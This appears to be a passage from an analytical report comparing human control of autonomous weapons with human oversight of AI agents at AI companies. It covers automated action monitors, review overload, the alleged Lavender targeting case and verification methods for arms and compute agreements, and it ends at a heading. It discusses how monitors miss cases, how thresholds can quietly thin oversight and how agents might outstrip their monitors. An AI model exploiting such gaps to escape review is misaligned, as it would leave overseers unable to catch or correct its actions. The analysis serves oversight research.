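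In weapons-control terms, about a quarter of the measured work has moved from roughly "in the loop" to roughly "on the loop" within six months. This figure is rough. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. A larger AI share also need not mean an equally large gain in speed.

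The same disclosure shows how the company oversees its agents without slowing them much. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. Reviewing each decision for 5 seconds would have taken more than 5,000 people working eight hours every day of the month. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to people.

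This resembles the defended area around the ship. People decide in advance what the monitor should stop, and software applies the decision faster than they could. The delay is small as long as an agent's actions take much longer than the check. If the check takes 2 seconds and the action a minute, monitoring adds about 3%. If agents become so fast that the action also takes 2 seconds, the same check will double the time. (Whether 50 cases a week amount to real human oversight of a billion decisions a month is another matter.)

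### A two-week pause and a seven-week lead

Companies can also pause work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week suspension that summer of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident involving OpenAI's own agents.

A two-week pause could use up more than a quarter of a typical lead, by one measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. Its analysts found that the 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 itself had led for 352 days.

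But the comparison exaggerates the danger. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. Sometimes the old and new leaders are from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024. The loss also seems smaller when measured in points. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 37 weeks later, scored 161.3. At that rate, two weeks of progress adds about 0.6 points, while the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost 12 points wide. Customers would struggle to notice such a small gap, although a company might still care about losing first place on the day a large client chooses a supplier.

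A pause may also stop less work than it seems to. In August, OpenAI placed further security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but they used more on other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

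The company's researchers had apparently found other uses for the chips. That makes restrictions on a single model less of a burden for the company that adopts them, and so easier to sustain when rivals do not follow. It also makes them less likely to slow the whole company. Computing power is an imperfect measure of what was lost, since researchers may learn less from an hour spent on an older model than from an hour on the newest one.

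### Why gains in AI research may compound

A company that finishes a better AI model early can use it to build the next one, so the time it saves in one round may shorten the next round as well. With weapons, a faster shot wins an engagement but does not make the next shot any faster.

Suppose two companies are building AI models, and each new generation would take either of them 12 months of work at the old human pace. One company keeps human review at 10% of that work and the other at 2%. AI does the rest, at twice the human pace for the first generation, and its speed doubles with each generation to reach 32 times the human pace by the fifth. The first generation takes the careful company 6.6 months and its rival 6.1, so the rival leads by about two weeks. After five generations, the careful company has taken 16.5 months and the rival 12.6. The rival's lead is then almost four months,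 enough for six more generations at the pace of its fifth, which took less than three weeks.

If the AI's speed had stayed at 2, the rival's lead after five generations would have been 2.4 months, less than half the time it needed for a single generation. The danger to the careful company therefore depends mainly on the assumption that each model makes research much faster than the last did. If each generation also took more work than the one before, both companies would slow down, but the gap might not close, because people would have to review the extra work too.

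Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if its models never learned to choose research problems well, since each researcher could direct far more work. This seems to confuse a very large speedup with one that keeps compounding. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and people continue to do it, Amdahl's law limits the company to 20 times its original speed, however good its AI gets. Gains can compound beyond that limit only if AI also takes over more of the choosing.

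There is some evidence that this is happening. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. For the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But in 127 other cases, where the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

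A second experiment has a similar weakness. Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

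Sceptics can add that the productivity estimates rest on poor data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed and divided its questions. Earlier METR research found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. OpenAI says that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents produce, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

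None of this rules out compounding. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI will greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing evidence cannot settle the matter.

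Judging by the figures, AI probably does much more of the work than it did a year ago, research has sped up by a smaller and disputed amount, and nobody has shown that the gains compound strongly. But companies act on what they expect, so managers who believe that a two-week lead could grow into a lead of several generations will be tempted to cut review even before it has slowed them much.

### Oversight that catches errors

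All these calculations treat review as lost time, but reviewers also find mistakes. Senator Gallego made this argument about weapons when he warned that badly tested ones might fire on American troops. In AI research, human help is often the reason a task succeeds at all. OpenAI looked at agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours and found that over half of the successful ones in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Without that help, the agents might have finished sooner but produced work that nobody could use.

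The 100-day project shows when human review is worth the time it takes. Suppose a serious undetected mistake would ruin a training run and delay the company by 40 days. With AI at twice human speed, cutting human review from 10 days to 2 saves 4 days, so the cut is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a mistake by less than 10 percentage points. With AI at 50 times human speed, the same cut saves almost 8 days, and the company can accept an increase of nearly 20 points. Human review is therefore easier to justify now than it will be when AI is faster, unless mistakes also come to cause longer delays.

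Mistakes could well become less damaging, at least when the company can repair them. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. The faster AI can repair a mistake, the less a company gains by having people prevent it. But no one can undo firing a missile at an airliner or releasing model files that anyone can copy.

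AI may also become better than people at review. Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that led to past incidents on its public chatbot site, though it would not have caught the rest. The result supports the claim that more checking improves the product, but it gives a company no commercial reason to have people do the checking.

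When a bug takes down its own website or spoils its own training run, the company suffers most of the damage, so it would have people check for such bugs even without a rule. It suffers much less of the damage when its model helps a stranger attack a hospital, or when a flaw in one model passes unnoticed into the next and does harm years later. A rival can still save time by skipping the review meant to catch those errors.

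## How oversight can be kept in name and lost in substance

A company or an army can also save that time without openly skipping a review. It can keep the rule that a person must approve each decision, and give each person more decisions to approve.

Suppose a programmer spends two hours a day checking changes that her colleagues propose to their company's software. They propose eight a day, so she has 15 minutes for each. Then they start using AI and propose 24 a day, which leaves her five minutes for each. A rival is releasing new features quickly, and her manager asks why changes wait so long for her approval. The AI's changes are nearly always sound, so she starts to read only the summaries. After some months, at her manager's suggestion, changes begin to go live automatically unless she objects. She has moved from in the loop to on the loop. Nobody decided to end human review, and the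 company can still truthfully claim that a person oversees every change.

Her growing trust is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking it. A person may follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The habit is hard to break because it usually leads to the right decision. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything is also right 99 times in 100, and the one mistake may go unnoticed for months.

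People check more when they expect to answer for the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experimental research from 1996 by Mosier and colleagues, in which participants who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But reviewers can also lose the ability to check. The paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the material less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they did not save a significant amount of time.

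Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are already shifting from approving to watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but also interrupt it more. The Decoder reports that the longest stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. A user who interrupts at the right moments may oversee an agent better than one who clicks "approve" on every step.

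It is less clear that anyone is watching closely inside the AI companies. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic was pushing toward a stage of AI adoption at which people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of nominal oversight in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published a report by Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers (The Washington Times, 2024). Abraham alleges that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists of people to kill without checking why the system had chosen them (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure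 that it was a man, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune (2024), which summarised these claims, could not verify them. The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

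If these figures are right, the length of the list largely explains the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same officer would need about nine years. If "90% accurate" meant that one person in ten on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would catch only the women among them.

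The Israeli military denies the allegations. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. Under its procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. The procedures also require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike.

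Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also defend the process. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of it and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they said they did, and staff can be hurried even when the rules are strict. The officers also did not claim that Lavender attacked anyone without human approval. A 20-second check at an earlier stage did limited damage if the people in the target room then examined each case afresh. If they assumed that someone had already checked, the extra stages added little beyond formal approval. The IDF has given no figures for the time spent on each target or the number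 rejected, either of which would help show which of these happened.

The pressure in Gaza came from the army's own demand for targets, not from a rival with faster machines. The case is therefore better evidence of how volume affects human review than of how competition does, although a country that feared a well-equipped enemy would presumably also want many targets quickly.

### Accidents that an attentive operator would miss

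An operator with plenty of time can still approve an action that leads to disaster. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argued in 2019 that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", and that assurances of meaningful human control are therefore "largely inadequate".

The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about systems, such as nuclear power plants, in which many parts interact in complicated ways and faults spread quickly. Sooner or later a few minor faults combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and the operators cannot work out what is happening in time. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even when everyone does their job.

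In a hypothetical air-defence unit, a software update has changed how the system labels aircraft. On the same day, a radio fault delays an airliner's flight plan, and the operator's screen shows the label "hostile" without showing how uncertain it is. Each fault would be harmless alone, but together they lead a careful operator to approve a shot at the airliner. A second approver looking at the same screen would probably approve it too.

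This problem exists without competition, but competition can make it worse. Spare time, independent sensors and the option of waiting all help people notice that something is wrong, and a military gives these up to become faster. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a weapon picks a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time.

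Maas's argument is stronger against the assurances than against human control itself. A commander who restricts a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour limits the damage from any accident there, even one that nobody understands until afterwards. The argument is strongest against making a person's approval of each shot the main safeguard.

### How practice moves under an undefined phrase

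US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, so it is hard to say when a unit has fallen below the standard. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each target in the first month of a war, two minutes in the sixth and 20 seconds in the twelfth. At each reduction, their commander can argue that a faster enemy or better software has made a shorter check appropriate. The shorter check soon becomes normal practice, which makes the next reduction look small.

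"Meaningful human control" has the same weakness. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the term contentious because its meaning depends on how people define "meaningful" and "control". More concrete labels can also mislead when one drone fits several of them, as the Altius does. A government could truthfully say such a drone has a human in the loop while referring to only one of its modes.

Loose wording is reasonable because no single minimum level of human oversight would suit both an incoming missile and an attack on a house. But in peacetime a military could set a separate minimum for each type of mission and require a named officer to sign any decision to lower it, which would not stop practice from changing but would show who approved the change.

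AI companies also describe human oversight loosely. Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research was automated to a level at which a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person can do all of this without understanding the work.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Software companies record who reviewed what, so a gradual loss of review is easier to measure there than in war. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code.

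| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a human reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment.

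AI probably caused much, but not all, of the growth in output. The researchers compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. call "essentially flat", and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly. But developers undo only the mistakes that somebody notices. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they studied one company with unusually favourable conditions for AI. A manager who saw these figures could still reasonably conclude that people had been reviewing more than they needed to and that the automated reviewers were doing a good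 job. Some silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading, since the study did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

Reviewers did scrutinize AI's work. Once the target was in place, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and were no less likely to receive human review. This fits an overloaded workforce better than one that had come to trust AI's code in particular.

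Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in public AI software from 224 organisations. Among pull requests with no detected use of AI, the share that people reviewed stayed at about 80%, so compliance with a rule requiring human review would have shown almost no change. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. For AI-assisted pull requests, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level.

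Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and other studies of open-source software have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents studied received more comments on average than those written by people.

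### Thirty-six seconds per action

AI agents can overwhelm reviewers even if people look only at the actions that matter. Take the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, and assume that each takes one consequential action an hour, such as changing a training run or gaining access to a new system. Assume also that the company has 300 reviewers on duty. Each must then judge 100 actions an hour, which leaves

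*3,600 seconds ÷ 100 = 36 seconds per action*

with no breaks. This is not much longer than the check alleged in Gaza. The real rate of consequential actions is unknown, but one an hour is not an extravagant guess, because the agents made about 45 decisions an hour each in August 2026.

Agents also work at night, and keeping 300 reviewers on duty around the clock would take about 1,260 people on 40-hour weeks. To give each action ten minutes, the company would need 5,000 reviewers on duty, or 21,000 staff. If it kept 300 on duty but doubled the number of agents to keep up with a rival, the time to review each action would fall from 36 seconds to 18.

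The usual answer is to have AI systems monitor the agents and pass only suspicious cases to people. If the monitors passed on one action in 100, the same 300 reviewers would have an hour for each case. This is an improvement, but a company under pressure could save money by keeping only three reviewers, who would have the same 36 seconds per case as before.

Anthropic's own monitoring passes far fewer cases to people. Mint reports that about 50 reach them each week, out of roughly 100,000 transcripts that software flags for further automated review, or one in 2,000. Those may be the right cases to read, but people depend on software to choose them.

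A person cannot correct a mistake that the monitor fails to pass on. Monitors may share the blind spots of the systems they watch, especially if a company builds both in similar ways, and they may miss harm that builds up through many small, innocent-looking steps. They also raise false alarms, and someone who has dismissed 50 of those in a row may dismiss the next case too quickly. Reviewers can develop automation bias towards the monitor as easily as towards the agent. And the company decides how suspicious a case must be before a person sees it, so it can reduce human oversight by changing a threshold while every rule stays in place. (An agent more capable than its monitor raises further difficulties.)

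### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

The simplest sign of whether people are exercising judgment is how long they spend on each decision. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the intelligence on a suspected militant, whatever the rules say. But an average can mislead. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each of 99 routine actions and an hour on the dangerous one averages about 38 seconds, and may be doing the job well. Long times can mislead too. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took 20% longer to pass review, but they may have spent the extra time waiting in a queue. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the file open and do something else.

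Another sign is how often people refuse. Someone who has never rejected a target in a thousand cases may not be free to reject one, may not be looking, or may have seen only good targets. A high refusal rate can result from careful reviewers, a bad machine or a quota. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15% while human review became thinner, so counting unmerged pull requests as refusals would have made oversight appear to be getting stricter. Refusals are more informative when someone later examines a sample of both approved and rejected cases and counts the mistakes in each.

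Planted errors come closer to measuring whether oversight catches problems. An army can include a civilian's file in a targeting exercise, and a company can direct an AI system to attempt sabotage in a controlled test to see whether the company's normal checks catch it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a related test of understanding, the comprehension audit, in which staff explain AI-written work to an independent auditor without AI help.

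Catching a few planted errors does little to prove that a reviewer is reliable, though. A reviewer who misses one planted error in five will still catch ten in a row about 11% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditors must examine 90 at random for a 99% chance of finding even one failure. If 25% would fail, 17 audits are enough. Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests, and testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, which would not include a normal accident of the sort Maas describes.

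A reviewer needs the power to stop the work without being punished for it. Bodkin and colleagues want a failed audit to halt any release that depends on the audited work, with no disciplinary action or bad performance review for the staff involved. They recognise that companies may weaken the audits to stay ahead of their rivals. A formal right to stop can be worthless if everyone knows that the last person to use it was passed over for promotion. If nobody has used the right, it may be because nothing has gone wrong or because nobody dares. Frequent stops don't prove that the right works either, since people may feel free to halt minor projects but never the model that the company is racing to release.

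The best evidence that oversight is real is a case in which someone stopped something expensive, turned out to be wrong, and kept their standing. Mosier and colleagues found that holding reviewers accountable encourages them to check more carefully. But if reviewers aren't protected when they make such mistakes, accountability can also create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

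## What rivals can verify about each other's oversight

An army or a company can plant errors to test its own reviewers and count how often they refuse approval. A rival usually can't do either. It has to judge the oversight from outside, and its opponent has good reason to mislead it.

A remotely piloted armed drone already has cameras and a computer on board, so making it autonomous may take only new software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that for some semi-autonomous weapons, the change could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Few armed forces would let inspectors read all the code, and inspectors who did would learn only what was installed that day. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state can update its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could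 build another missile.

States can avoid having to verify autonomy by banning something visible. If they feared swarms of small anti-personnel drones, they could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries already have armed drones, and he does not expect those countries to give them up soon.

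Lamberth and Scharre also suggest devices that would alert inspectors whenever a weapon's software changed. They warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like preparation to cheat.

### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann concluded that nobody could prove in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. It would work roughly like this:

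1. An operator at a console selects a target and orders the attack. The console records what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
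3. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
5. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the hashes. A spy who stole them would learn nothing useful.
6. Months later, when the details no longer matter militarily, the inspectors ask for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked wrong. They compute the hashes again and compare them.

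If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. If the weapon fired before the command, the command cannot have caused the attack. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves on impact send their data to the control station just before they strike. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

He also suggests signs that might make inspectors suspicious, such as very fast reactions or more separate groups of drones than the operators could have controlled. If 10,000 drones each attacked a different target within ten minutes, and each approval took 5 seconds, the attacker would have needed at least 84 operators, so inspectors would have reason to question a unit with only ten consoles.

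The hash shows that a record is unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with. An operator could sit with his hands on the controls while software chose the targets and issued the commands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave an order. They also want commanders to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, but no camera can record what a commander relied on, so an officer who approved a target after a 20-second glance would leave a record with no sign of a problem.

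Records can also be missing. A secret, unregistered drone has no glass box, so investigators would need wreckage or witnesses. Jamming could also cut the link just after an operator gave a lawful command but before the code reached the weapon. If honest armies often had such gaps in their records, a dishonest army could leave its autonomous attacks unrecorded without standing out.

Gubrud and Altmann were also optimistic because they expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that a state would struggle to hide. That was more reassuring in 2013 than it is now, when armies can test new drone software in war. Altmann himself says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat, and he does not know whether states would hand over their records.

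### Why openness can be dangerous

The hashes are meant to reassure a rival without revealing anything else. Most inspections reveal much more, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. A deal has to be transparent enough for one side to detect cheating without making the other side an easy target.

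In a simplified version of their model, a state keeps a deal if

*chance of exposure × reward for complying ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming*

Suppose a state that secretly arms has a 10% chance of success in a given period. Success would be worth 60 to it, and the attempt uses resources worth 1. Its temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The deal saves the two sides 10 in total, and its rival can offer it all 10 as a reward for complying.

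If the rival relies on spies who have a 20% chance of noticing an unfinished project, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, because success also exposes the project. The state's expected loss is only 2.8, so it cheats. If the rival instead has inspectors with an 80% chance of noticing, the chance of exposure rises to 82% and the expected loss to 8.2, so the state complies.

But if the inspectors also learn something that would be worth 5 to the rival in a war, the rival will keep the deal only if it gets at least 5 of the savings. That leaves 5 for the reward, so the expected loss from cheating falls to 4.1 and the state cheats again. In this example no deal works, with or without inspectors, although a deal would make both sides better off.

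Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in history. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

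*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Under some of the others, states only report on themselves or consult each other, so fewer than 60% had independent inspection. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so its categories may be rough.

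A treaty can work without compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, which have none. But unlike autonomous drones, these weapons offer armies little they cannot get in other ways.

Wan and colleagues think verification requires rivals to trust each other at a time when both feel vulnerable, but Coe and Vaynman argue that enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. In a later book, Vaynman finds that rivals sometimes accept intensive verification when political change at home, such as a new leader, makes the future uncertain. On either account, a deal needs more than the technology for checking.

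### What a large training run gives away

A state that builds a frontier model has more to hide than one that changes a drone's software. Suppose it wants to train a model secretly with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, using 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training takes

*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds*

or about 145 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts for almost five months. It also needs power lines, cooling equipment and a very large order of chips, which only a few companies can make. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

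The state could spread the chips over 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw 7 megawatts, making it much harder to recognise from a satellite. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

Better algorithms also make cheating easier. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If frontier models improved at that rate, the same training run would need a sixteenth of the computing after three years, and 6,250 chips could finish it in 145 days. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then apply to more and more ordinary users.

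Nuclear inspectors have dealt with some of the same difficulties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists several, including well-resourced cheats, protecting secrets, and counting items with both peaceful and military uses across a whole country. The last matters a great deal, according to *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, because states need more monitoring when they cannot easily tell military from civilian use. A data centre is easy to see, but from outside it looks the same whether it is training a weapons model or running a shopping website's chatbot.

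### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a state has described its computing accurately, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres did no other large-scale computing, and that it has no hidden data centres. A sensible cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 90% of false descriptions but only 30% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre.

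The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it needs | How it could fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code or data that break the rules | Chips that both sides trust | Design flaws or hidden backdoors | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Vetted devices and access to encrypted traffic | The taps see only part of the traffic | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest version |
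| Sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Sensors and a data centre that both sides trust | Small violations disappear in measurement error | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Safe ways to report and regular contact with inspectors | The cheat involves only a few loyal people | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Access to staff and an agreed list of questions | Staff lie convincingly | Could start soon |
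| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | A capable intelligence service | The other side keeps its secrets well | Already common in arms control |

The first layer would give the clearest view. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. A feature called Confidential Computing could also let a rival test the model without seeing its inner workings. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology, and a hostile government would look for more. If existing chips proved unsafe, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

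Sensors let inspectors check computing without trusting the chips, but they are less precise. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work in a trusted data centre to see whether the results were about the same. They would then use power readings to check that the declared work accounted for nearly all the computing. With a 5% error on 100,000 chips, a state could hide the work of 5,000.

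Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method for telling training from everyday use. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could answer users' written questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Cameras and physical inspections could confirm the wiring without anyone reading the code. But the limits might also block legitimate work with video, and new training methods might get around them.

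They also describe a secure processor sealed in a box with each AI chip, which would monitor what the chip did and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the box. In late 2024 they thought a version that only checked the chips' location might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors could count chips by hand straight away, if governments let them in.

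Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but its value depends on how many people know about the violation. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 3% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. If the company needed only ten carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 26%. Such small groups become more practical as AI takes over more of the research, so whistleblowing may become less reliable just as the models become more dangerous.

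Better monitoring can make a deal harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The deal's opponents abroad use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more fearful. AI strengthens both the demand for access and the fear of spying, because a program that finds a secret training run in power data may also work out a laboratory's schedule from it.

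Rivals have to decide how much doubt to accept, because no instrument can determine that for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

### Computing power is not oversight

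A rival could use most of the layers to learn how much computing a company used and for what, but not whether anybody was in charge of its AI agents. Suppose two companies run the same agents on the same number of chips. At one, a person reads and approves every risky action, while at the other, a manager has switched the approvals off. Their power meter readings and chip counts could be almost identical, and both could truthfully declare every training run.

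Even a deliberate slowdown can be invisible from outside. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, its researchers shifted most of the freed computing to other models. For every 100 chips previously doing the restricted work, a rival monitoring the power supply would have seen a net drop equivalent to about nine chips. The rival could not have told whether the drop came from caution or from a few broken servers.

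Chips could provide some evidence about oversight. If a company's software is supposed to wait for approval before an agent acts, a secure chip could certify that this version of the software was running. The company could also seal a record of each decision with a cryptographic hash, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for attacks. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a billion decisions a month would take up only 32 gigabytes. But a rival would still not know whether the approval came from an attentive person, a bored one or a script that approved everything.

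Human control of weapons and human oversight of AI are about equally hard to verify from a distance. Oversight of AI is easier to verify up close, because the people who supervise a company's agents mostly work in offices in peacetime, and an outsider could sit beside them. No army would let a rival's inspector do that in a command post during a war.

### Outsiders inside the company

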